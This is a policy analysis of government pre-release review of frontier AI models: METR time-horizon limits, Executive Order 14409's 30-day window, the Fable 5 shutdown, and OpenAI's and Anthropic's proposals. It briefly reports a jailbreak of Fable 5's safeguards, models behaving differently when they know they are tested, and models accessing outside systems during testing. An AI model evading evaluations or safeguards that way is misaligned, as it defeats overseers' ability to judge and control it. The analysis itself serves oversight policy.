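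Testers also have to know how long a person would need. METR normally pays skilled people to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a sense of the cost. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people attempting every task:

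50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours.

The essay puts the cost at more than a million dollars. Twenty experts working 40 hours a week would need four weeks to do the job, not counting the time needed to invent the tasks.

Evaluators can do this work before a model arrives, so it needn't use up the review window. But the results don't stay useful for long. A set of tasks that could measure horizons up to 108 hours would cover two more doublings from 27 hours, and at the current pace models would reach its limit in

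2 × 3.6 = 7.2 months.

AI systems can't yet take over the design of evaluations. METR asked models to invent new ones, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving quickly at tasks with checkable answers, which are the easiest to test automatically, but they help least with building tests of judgement.

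A time horizon also depends on analysis choices that the single number doesn't show. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. If the estimates of human completion times were consistently off by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

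The trend is therefore solid enough for planning, but a single horizon is weak evidence of whether a model has crossed a precise threshold. More days with the model wouldn't correct a mistake in the human times. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, so good behaviour during a review is limited evidence of how they will behave afterwards.

### What later evidence added about Mythos Preview

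Claude Mythos Preview shows what outsiders can learn after a review has finished. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. Anthropic claimed a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on many cybersecurity tests.

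About nine weeks after the announcement, Epoch AI compiled the public evidence into one index of about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a weakness. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Anthropic's claim about exploitation therefore held up well, although the size of the jump remained quite uncertain.

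The sceptics' comparison had gone wrong for two reasons. Some tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Both models also scored near the maximum on many of the available benchmarks, which hid the gap between them. New benchmarks with more room at the top, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, then showed the gap.

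Testers needed the finished version and harder tests to solve these two problems, not more time on the old benchmarks. This is an argument for starting a review window only when the developer has supplied the version it intends to release, or for testing again if that version changes.

Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance at finding vulnerabilities. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so people were also spending far more on the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with that budget.

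Results from curl, a heavily audited code library, support this doubt. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found just one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch thinks the model's advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws are serious. That could still matter a great deal, because people would waste less time checking its reports.

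This evidence came from many organisations running the model on their own code, so a longer test inside Anthropic could not easily have produced it. Even with that evidence, Epoch could not separate the effect of the model's ability from that of the extra spending. Doing so would require giving older and newer models the same budget on the same code. Testers could run that experiment before release if they had time to prepare it.

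### An illustration of when to stop

Every extra day of testing may reveal a flaw, but it also delays whatever good the model would do and whatever its developer would earn. A simple rule is to continue while

h(t) × H > c.

Here h(t) is the chance of finding a serious flaw on day t, H is the harm avoided by finding it, and c is the cost of one more day's delay. The numbers below are invented. Suppose the daily chance starts at 2% and halves every ten days, because testers find the easy flaws first:

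h(t) = 0.02 × 2^(−t/10).

Set c at 1, so that H measures harm in days of delay. A flaw with H = 100 does as much harm as 100 days of delay. The testers should stop when the expected benefit of another day has fallen to its cost:

t = 10 × log₂(0.02 × H).

| Harm avoided (H) | Stop after about | Expected number of serious flaws found by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 days | 0.14 |
| 500 | 33 days | 0.26 |
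| 2,500 | 56 days | 0.28 |

Making the harm five times greater adds about 23 days each time. The last 23 days find very little, about 0.02 flaws on average, but they are worthwhile if each flaw is bad enough:

0.023 × 2,500 ≈ 58,

which is well above the 23 that the delay costs. With H = 500 the same days would be worth about 12, and the testers should go home.

The stopping times depend heavily on the assumed rates. If the daily chance halved every 20 days, all three would double. Reviewers rarely know these rates for a new model, so they can't use the formula to choose between windows of 14, 30 and 90 days.

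A smooth decline in the chance of finding something is also unrealistic. Testers who spend their first week setting up access have almost no chance of finding anything that week, and the chance can jump again later when a tester thinks of a new attack or the developer changes the model. Applied literally, the rule would end such a review on its first day, so testers need to compare the review's total benefit with its total cost before applying the rule to its later days.

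The formula counts a flaw as harmless once someone finds it, but the developer still has to repair it and the testers have to check the repair. It leaves out flaws that the available tests can't detect, however long the testers work. It also doesn't distinguish between a model the developer can patch after release and one whose weights anyone can download, for which H would be much larger.

Finally, the formula does not account for who bears the cost of a delay and who bears the harm from a missed flaw. A developer loses sales during a delay, but most of the harm may fall on other people. If the developer counts only 100 of a total harm of 2,500, it will want to stop testing after ten days, although 56 days would be better for the public.

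## How the United States settled on a window of up to 30 days

In May 2026, the White House was considering a draft executive order that included a 90-day review period, according to *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, while some in the industry reportedly wanted 14 days. President Trump called off the signing on 21 May, after technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the ceremony, according to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*. On 2 June, he signed a revised version without a ceremony. This version, Executive Order 14409, set the window at up to 30 days.

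Supporters of a review worried mainly about hacking. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had raised the prospect of attackers finding and exploiting software flaws on a large scale, and officials wanted agencies, hospitals and banks to repair their systems first. Opponents feared that a long review would amount to regulation and slow American companies while Chinese rivals caught up. Trump reportedly found the draft too regulatory. Tech Jack Solutions' *No Gate, Just Sharing* mentions reports, which the White House had not confirmed, of lobbying calls from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks.

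The order gives no reason for choosing 30 days, and the figure looks more like a compromise than a calculation. A 14-day window contains ten working days, as many as METR had for Claude Mythos 5.1. A 30-day window contains about 21, close to the EU's example, and a 90-day window about 64. In 64 working days, testers could have examined a model, waited for repairs and examined it again. The cut from 90 days to 30 probably left the government without time for that second examination.

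The White House presented the result as limited. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", it wrote on social media, in a post quoted by PBS. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order an imperfect step in the right direction, but worried that it was vague about how models would be chosen for review.

### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CAISI has no named role in this decision, although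 its parent body, NIST, advised on the design of the process.

Only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition. Because the test is classified, developers can't look up the threshold. Latham & Watkins advise companies with strong cyber models to expect to ask the government whether the order covers them. The order sets no deadline for the government's answer.

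A company with a covered model can then give the government access for "up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is also a trusted partner and gets access first. The window closes when the next partners get the model, which may be weeks before the public does.

Thirty days is a maximum, and the order has no minimum. A company that gave the government two days would still comply with the order. The days are counted back from the partner release, whose date the company chooses, so a company that hands its model over late shortens the review unless it also postpones that release. The order has no rule for what happens if the testers are still working when the window closes, so on paper the company can go ahead with the release.

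Participation is voluntary, and under section 3(c) nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The president gave up little by conceding this. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement unless an existing statute allowed it or Congress passed a new one.

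The protection is also narrow. It limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Section 5 also gives companies no right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue under the order if the government insisted on keeping a model past the 30-day limit. The Commerce Department could still use its export control powers against a model, as it did ten days after Trump signed the order.

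### One model's calendar

Suppose Northlight wants to launch its model Heron to the American public on Tuesday 1 June 2027, after giving security firms nearly four weeks to use it on their own software. If the NSA designates Heron and Northlight offers the full window, the calendar looks like this.

| Date | What happens | Limit in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Before 5 April | Northlight asks whether the order covers Heron, and the NSA decides | No deadline |
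| 5 April | The government gets access | At most 30 days before partner release; no minimum |
| 5 May | Security firms and other trusted partners get access | No set length for this stage |
| 1 June | General access | No approval required |

The government first sees Heron 57 days before the public does. If Northlight delivers the model on 28 April and keeps to its plan, the testers have only a week.

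Several press accounts give a different end point. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) says the government gets access 30 days before public release, and California Insider says 30 days before "a full public release". By those accounts, the government would get Heron on 2 May, only three days before the security firms. Both also present the 30-day maximum as a fixed period. The Congressional Research Service gives the right end point, but its summary also omits "up to" and describes "a window of 30 days".

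The order contains no test of energy use, so a small, efficient model could qualify if it was good enough at hacking. JURIST, however, also describes covered models as the most powerful, "high energy" ones available.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The agencies had until 1 August to write the framework that would put section 3 into practice. Two disputes arose before they finished.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive barring foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing the government for records, says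 in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The legal basis was export control law. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it, which lawyers call a deemed export. Greenberg Traurig know of no earlier case in which the United States used export controls this way. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that the regulations fit poorly, partly because a chatbot's answers don't exist until somebody asks for them, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access alone is not a release. The department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items instead, but the category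 that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that Trump's officials rescinded in May 2025.

The directive gave no details of the security concern. According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, the directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and officials also worried about China gaining access. *Suspending Fable 5 access* reports that an administration official told Axios the government had earlier tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the launch.

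Anthropic obeyed the directive but disputed the reason for it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that if such a finding justified a recall, no leading developer could launch a model, because every company's safeguards have similar weaknesses. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

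Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in later tests, three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had. In one case the Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code exploiting a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, and Amazon and the government had the report and could repeat the comparison. The government has published no contrary evidence. Unless it knew something more, the jailbreak was a weak reason for a worldwide shutdown.

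The two sides settled over the next two and a half weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. By Anthropic's account, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the length at two weeks, which is right only for the organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June.

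Anthropic also promised that if a future model materially advances the frontier in an area relevant to national security, selected government partners will get expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with help from Anthropic's engineers. The company began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that would score jailbreaks on how much ability they unlock, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to use and to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same work. An agreed scale might have settled the June argument much faster.

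The government had taken part in tests of Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, alongside the UK institute and private testers. But there was no agreement on what kind of finding should delay a release or who could order a delay. Officials couldn't hold the model back before the launch, so they turned to a power that worked only afterwards, when a stoppage disrupted every customer. Two more weeks of review before 9 June would have delayed access to something new, which is usually less harmful than suddenly removing something people have begun to rely on.

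### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day the government restored some organisations' access to Mythos 5, OpenAI confirmed that its GPT-5.6 models would go first to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the limited rollout to pressure from the administration. It lasted about two weeks before OpenAI made the models generally available.

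The government issued no public order in this case, so there was no published legal basis and no formal finding about what made GPT-5.6 dangerous. OpenAI complied with the request. The arrangement resembled section 3 in that the government helped choose which partners got the model early, but the framework for doing this didn't exist yet.

OpenAI's customers were disrupted less than Anthropic's, because nobody lost a product they were already using. But OpenAI received an informal request, which is harder to challenge than a directive. A company can contest a written order in court, and lawyers can argue over whether it fits the statute, as they did with the export controls.

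These two episodes persuaded critics from different political camps that the voluntary scheme was a licensing system in practice. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the episodes confirmed its author's earlier warning about involuntary preapproval. On the left, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick helped their case by writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

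"Licensing" is the wrong word for the June order. The directive to Anthropic rested on older powers, and no published rule prevented OpenAI from launching to everyone on 26 June. The word comes closer to describing the choice OpenAI faced, because the company had just seen a rival lose its best product within hours. How often companies feel this pressure is harder to judge, since requests of this kind leave little public record.

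### The framework nobody published

The administration finished the framework on time. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported on 3 August that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, White House staff went through the final version with companies, and those present agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Uninvited companies did not see the final version.

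Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people briefed on that meeting. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, companies would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. If the limits on access apply to the developer's own staff, the review would also restrict internal use, which most pre-release reviews don't do.

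The framework leaves out open models and expressly avoids restricting them after release. The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. Open weights can't be recalled, so the framework excludes the models for which a check before release matters most. A defender of the exclusion could reply that Chinese developers will publish similar weights anyway, and that reviewing American ones would only disadvantage American developers. That is a reasonable argument against a long delay, but a weaker one against testing the models at all.

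Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This should make testers less likely to examine an early version that customers never use. But it also leaves less time for repairs and fits poorly with a review window that has to end before partners get the model.

Protect Democracy requested the framework's text in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public ask for federal records, and sued on 1 September. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, when CBS News reported on the growing concern about AI threats. It remained unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

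The government's answer of 30 October is the most informative disclosure so far. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government listed 30 records, totalling 60 pages, but withheld them all. One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a draft of the executive order from 24 May, three days after the cancelled signing. The government cited this draft as its record of the legal authority for the framework.

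The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that list the partners cleared to use a covered model before release. So the government was already clearing partners five weeks before it finished the framework. The index does not list the models or the length of any review, so outsiders can't tell how many models the messages concern or how long a typical review takes.

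### The case for secrecy and the trouble with planning

The administration has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published benchmark would show foreign governments which hacking abilities worry the United States most. It might also help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. The government says it derived the partner lists from confidential customer lists, and attackers could use a public list to find organisations that have a powerful model worth stealing. The government told Protect Democracy in a letter that releasing the withheld records could cause "grave damage to national security".

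These reasons apply much less to procedure. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and in August an official seemed to accept that the framework was unclassified. Speaking of unclassified documents in general, the official told Axios that their status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". But in October the government withheld the framework, citing, among other grounds, an exemption for classified information. It may have classified the framework in the meantime, or the framework's seven pages may include details from the benchmark. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds for withholding it.

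The practical objection to unknown rules is that they make it hard for a developer to set a launch date. Suppose Northlight has Heron ready for partners on 5 April. If the order doesn't cover Heron, the security firms can start that day and the public can have the model on 2 May. If the order does cover it and the government takes the full window, both dates are 30 days later. Northlight has to book servers and promise customers a date before it knows which dates apply, and the NSA has no deadline for telling it. In *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, Hess (2026) noted in late July that companies had already spent weeks unsure what the process would be and whether it was truly voluntary.

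Companies that attended the August meeting can plan around the procedure. Semafor pointed out that companies left out of the briefing would have to decide whether to join a scheme they hadn't read about. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that this favours the large developers. The argument applies less to most small companies, which don't have state-of-the-art models and so probably fall outside the framework under the reported definition. It matters most for a start-up about to catch up with the leaders, who would also most like to see such a company delayed.

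Secrecy also makes it hard to check whether officials treat rival companies alike. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) writes for Protect Democracy that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before and shouldn't be trusted blindly. Allen's organisation is a party to the lawsuit, but the concern would apply under any president. If one company's review takes five days and a competitor's takes 30, the difference could reflect the models' dangers or the companies' political connections, and outsiders can't tell which without seeing the rules or the dates.

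More than two dozen organisations from left and right wrote to the White House in September to ask it to publish the framework. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute, which seldom agree about regulation. In a passage quoted by Semafor, they wrote that the government has "a fundamental responsibility to share the parameters of the process". A version with the benchmark and the customer names blacked out could give them most of what they want. The government says it can't reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release, but that is hard to believe because it has already explained the rules to a room full of competing companies.

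## What happens when the review deadline passes

Under the voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409, a company can release its model even if the government hasn't finished reviewing it. If Congress made reviews compulsory and set a deadline for them, it would have to decide whether an unfinished review stops a launch. OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals for federal rules in June 2026. OpenAI's would let a company go ahead if the government ran out of time, while Anthropic's would let the government act against a company whose evaluator had too little time.

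### Four rules for an unfinished review

The simplest rules are to release the model by default or to hold it by default. A law could instead allow an extension for stated reasons, such as a test result that needs checking, but it would still need a rule for when the extra time runs out. A law could also permit limited release, where trusted partners get the model at the deadline and the public waits for the results. The company then earns some money and the testers can learn from real use, although a partner's employee could still misuse the model.

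Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed something close to hold by default in 2025. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, their bill would forbid anyone to deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless its developer complied with an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. The penalty would be $1 million a day, and an open-source release would count as deployment. But the bill would require developers only to comply with the programme, not to pass a test, so a company that had handed over everything the department wanted might be free to launch before the evaluation finished.

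Even a completed evaluation would miss some dangers. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes a paper by Ho and two colleagues, who wrote that "pre-deployment testing alone cannot identify all AI risks". Ho wanted Congress to add a system for reporting harm after release, which would be useful whichever default Congress chose for missed deadlines.

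Under Senator Mark Warner's bill of July 2026, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a company would have to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 calendar days (about 15 working days) before release. The bill has no explicit rule for what happens if the agency hasn't finished its review by then, so the outcome has to be inferred from the bill's penalties.

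Only a company that broke the access rule would be fined, at a rate of at least $100,000 for each day that its model is available without the agency's "voluntary security guidance". A company that gave access on time could probably launch on day 22 without the guidance, which is release by default. If it gave access late, it could have to keep paying until the guidance arrived, and the agency has no deadline for sending it.

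Warner's bill also gives an offender seven days to correct the violation by withdrawing the model and handing it to the agency. A company could launch without giving access and comply only if it got caught. This would be riskier for a company that would disappoint many customers by withdrawing its model than for one that publishes weights, because nobody can recall published weights.

### OpenAI's deadline for the government

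OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the day President Trump signed the June order, proposes that the most capable models undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI has enough expertise and staff. CAISI would assess the model's abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. Congress would set a deadline in law. Under an explicit speed clause, the developer could deploy the model "without penalty" if CAISI missed the deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints".

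CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. That week OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same case in person, urging lawmakers to reject pre-release approvals and fund testing at the Commerce Department (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*).

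The best reason for the speed clause is that it prevents a government from stopping every new model by leaving CAISI without enough testers. Under hold by default, a government could do this without any official having to find something wrong with a model or defend a decision in court. Because CAISI is so small, understaffing could also block models by accident.

OpenAI also wants to protect iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a model in frequent steps and learning from how people use each version. If every update had to wait for a full review, companies would probably release changes in bigger batches. Those would be harder to test, and the public would get safety fixes later.

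The blueprint therefore calls for thresholds for when a later version needs a new evaluation. These would also save testers' time. If an evaluation takes 20 working days, a company that updates its model every four weeks could keep one team permanently busy.

The thresholds would need careful drafting, because a model can change a great deal in small steps. Suppose a version needs a new evaluation if it scores at least 10% higher than its predecessor on some measure of dangerous ability. Five updates of 9% each would all escape, although together they would raise the score by

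1.09^5 − 1 ≈ 54%.

If the law compared each version with the last one CAISI had evaluated, the second update would trigger a review, because two increases of 9% make nearly 19%.

The proposal impressed some people who usually want stricter rules. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thezvi wrote that it "exceeds expectations a lot", but warned that the implementation details mattered.

### The objection about capacity

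In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that the requirement binds companies only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Companies have to go through an evaluation if CAISI can keep up with every release, but otherwise they only have to submit their models and wait for the deadline to pass. The rule is weakest when many powerful models arrive at once, which is when the public might most want someone to check them.

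The blueprint also relies on disclosure and liability. A company would have to publish CAISI's findings before launch, and it could be liable for severe harm afterward. Khan thinks this is workable for most risks but not for catastrophes, since a court case can't undo a biological attack. Khan suggests either giving CAISI enough money to meet its deadlines or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension.

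The House draft would give CAISI $100 million a year, but money might not be enough. Although running tests uses far less computing than training a model, Khan thinks the main difficulty would be hiring experts whom AI companies can pay much more, followed by the cost of building classified computing facilities.

An invented example shows what the shortage could do. CAISI has three teams, and each needs 20 working days to evaluate a model. The window is 21 working days, about the same as the 30 calendar days in the June order. Five companies submit models on the same morning. The teams finish three of them on day 20 and start on the other two on day 21, the last day of the window. They finish those on day 40, so the extra wait under hold by default is

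40 − 21 = 19 working days.

The table follows the two models left over, assuming that the tests find nothing serious enough to change the companies' plans.

| Rule | Partners can use the model from | The public can use it from | Days of testing before public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release by default | Day 22 | Day 22 | 1 |
| One extension of ten working days, then release | Day 32 | Day 32 | 11 |
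| Limited release until the review ends | Day 22 | Day 41 | 20 |
| Hold by default | Day 41 | Day 41 | 20 |

Under release by default, the two models in effect go on sale unexamined. One day might be enough to set up accounts.

Over a whole year, three teams would be more than enough for CAISI. Each could complete 12 evaluations in about 250 working days, for a total of 36, while the five companies would submit only 20 models if each submitted four. But evaluations could still run late when several models arrived together, which is likely when companies hurry to answer each other's launches. To guarantee an evaluation on time, CAISI would need five teams, which would be busy only a third of the time. Congress would have to pay testers to be available, as a town pays firefighters, even when they had no models to evaluate.

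The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models under the June order. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. The paper acknowledges that an extra assessor between the developer and the agencies would add time. An extra assessor would therefore help more with a queue of models than with a single urgent one.

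CAISI could also divide its time equally among the five models. Three teams working for 21 days provide 63 team-days, or 12.6 per model. Every model would get some testing, but METR's experience shows that much of an evaluation can't be shortened. Testing only the three most dangerous models might be better, if CAISI could identify them beforehand.

The default matters most for a model that nobody has examined. In the earlier illustration of when to stop testing, the daily chance of finding a serious flaw halved every ten days, so the first 20 days of testing would find four times as many flaws as the next 20. Holding back an unexamined model for a month is therefore much easier to justify than holding back one that testers have nearly finished testing, but OpenAI's rule would treat both the same way.

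Khan is right about capacity, but it matters more that CAISI can't block a release. Under the blueprint, a company could release a model even after a completed evaluation had found it dangerous. When the deadline passes, the public loses information, since the company may have no findings to publish. A company that expected a bad report would therefore benefit if CAISI never finished it. Congress could reduce this advantage by requiring CAISI to finish the evaluation after launch and requiring the company to tell customers that the evaluation was unfinished, neither of which the blueprint requires.

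It does include a recommendation that would partly have this effect. OpenAI wants federal agencies to keep frontier systems off their own computers unless the systems have had a "recognized safety evaluation". The government might therefore be unable to use a model released because CAISI ran out of time. That seems to conflict with the promise of no penalty, unless an evaluation by a certified private assessor would count. But the ban would give companies with government customers a good reason to help CAISI finish.

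### What OpenAI added in September

On 9 September, OpenAI again asked Congress for mandatory national rules. Shah's Reuters report, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, links the request to incidents in which AI models accessed outside systems during testing.

The new proposal, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), didn't change the speed clause. It refers readers to the June blueprint for the testing rules and doesn't specify how long a review would last. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants the requirements to depend on what a model can do and to cover only the handful of companies building the most capable systems.

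Lehane's post describes an alignment-evaluation gate as a safeguard that OpenAI had introduced for its own Astra model, to be applied before wider use inside the company, not before public release. The post doesn't support the claim in The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI wanted Congress to require "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment". OpenAI could remove its own gate whenever it liked, unlike one required by statute.

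Lehane went further than the June blueprint on one point, calling for shared standards on when AI development "should slow or stop". Lehane doesn't say who would decide whether a company had failed to meet such a standard, and the blueprint would not let CAISI stop a release. OpenAI will have to settle who can enforce the standards if it wants them to be more than advice.

The Next Web also objects that OpenAI already does most of what it wants the law to require, so the rules would cost smaller rivals more. Restricting the rules to a few rich companies answers much of this objection, but it doesn't help a company that is about to join that group and has never dealt with a government evaluation.

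A few days later Lehane backed part of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require independent audits of large developers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time OpenAI had supported a federal mandate for outside assessment. The audits would check a company's safety practices over time but would not require a review of a finished model before its launch.

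### Anthropic's penalty for rushed evaluations

Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* on 10 June, two days before the government directive that led the company to shut down its newest models. Reports of the proposal made it sound as if each release would need a licence. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* quotes Dario Amodei's accompanying essay, in which he wrote that the release of models that fall short of high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". Khan calls the plan an "FAA-style testing regime", after the US aviation regulator.

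These descriptions fit Amodei's essay better than they fit the framework. In the framework, Anthropic (2026) asks for a law under which large developers test their own models and "regularly engage" at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator reviews the developer's latest risk report, which comes out at least every six months. A developer must also publish a system card when it releases a substantially more capable model. The framework does not require the developer to wait for the evaluator before a launch.

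Suppose Northlight publishes a risk report on 1 March and releases Heron a month later. Northlight's next report isn't due until 1 September, so Heron could be on sale for five months before the evaluator has a report that covers it. The evaluator would still be entitled to see the system card and test the model in the meantime.

The framework also offers governments several options that would "block or deter" dangerous models, rather than recommending one particular power to block releases. Governments could start with the mildest option. Deterrence could mean a large fine after the release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a shorter summary, also uses the phrase "block or deter".

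Under the main option, a government agency could act after any of four violations:

- The developer hasn't completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator wasn't qualified or independent enough.
- The evaluator lacked "sufficient time and/or access" for a high-integrity evaluation.
- The developer or the evaluator found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

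The agency could then seek a fine or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation. In extreme cases, it could require the developer to restrict a model that is already on sale. A company that rushed the evaluation of one model might therefore keep selling it but have to delay the next.

Anthropic suggests several ways to stop an agency from abusing this power. The agency could be required to go to court for every penalty. If a catastrophe were imminent, it could impose a temporary restriction that would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set period. It could also be allowed to act only on the four violations, not on its own opinion of a model's risks. This last limit would protect companies from political favouritism, but it would leave the agency unable to act if its own scientists discovered a danger that the independent evaluator had missed.

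When testers run short of time, OpenAI's speed clause frees the company, while Anthropic's rule treats the lack of time as a violation and exposes the company to a penalty. Congress could adopt both rules because they concern different testers. OpenAI's concerns CAISI. A company can't hire more staff for CAISI, so it seems unfair to penalize the company for CAISI's delays. Anthropic's concerns evaluators that the company engages itself, and the company can give them earlier access and more days. Each rule places the consequences of a delay on the side with more power to prevent it.

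However, companies wouldn't always control when evaluators are available. If five developers wanted the same three qualified evaluators in the same month, two would have to wait or risk a violation. Anthropic recognises that there are too few evaluators and asks governments to help fund more. Until there are enough, a careful developer could face a penalty for a shortage it didn't cause.

"Sufficient" would also need a definition. The framework doesn't set a number of days, which allows for differences between models but makes a violation hard to prove. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 and called its findings preliminary. A court could take that as evidence that the time was too short. Anthropic could reply that METR's months-long assessments were the evaluation that counted. Developers might start asking evaluators to sign a statement that they had enough time, and an evaluator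 hoping for another contract would find it hard to refuse.

### A power to block that expires

The FRONTIER Act would give the government a power that neither OpenAI's blueprint nor the June order grants. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July, having developed it from their earlier draft of the Great American AI Act (Office of Jay Obernolte, 2026).

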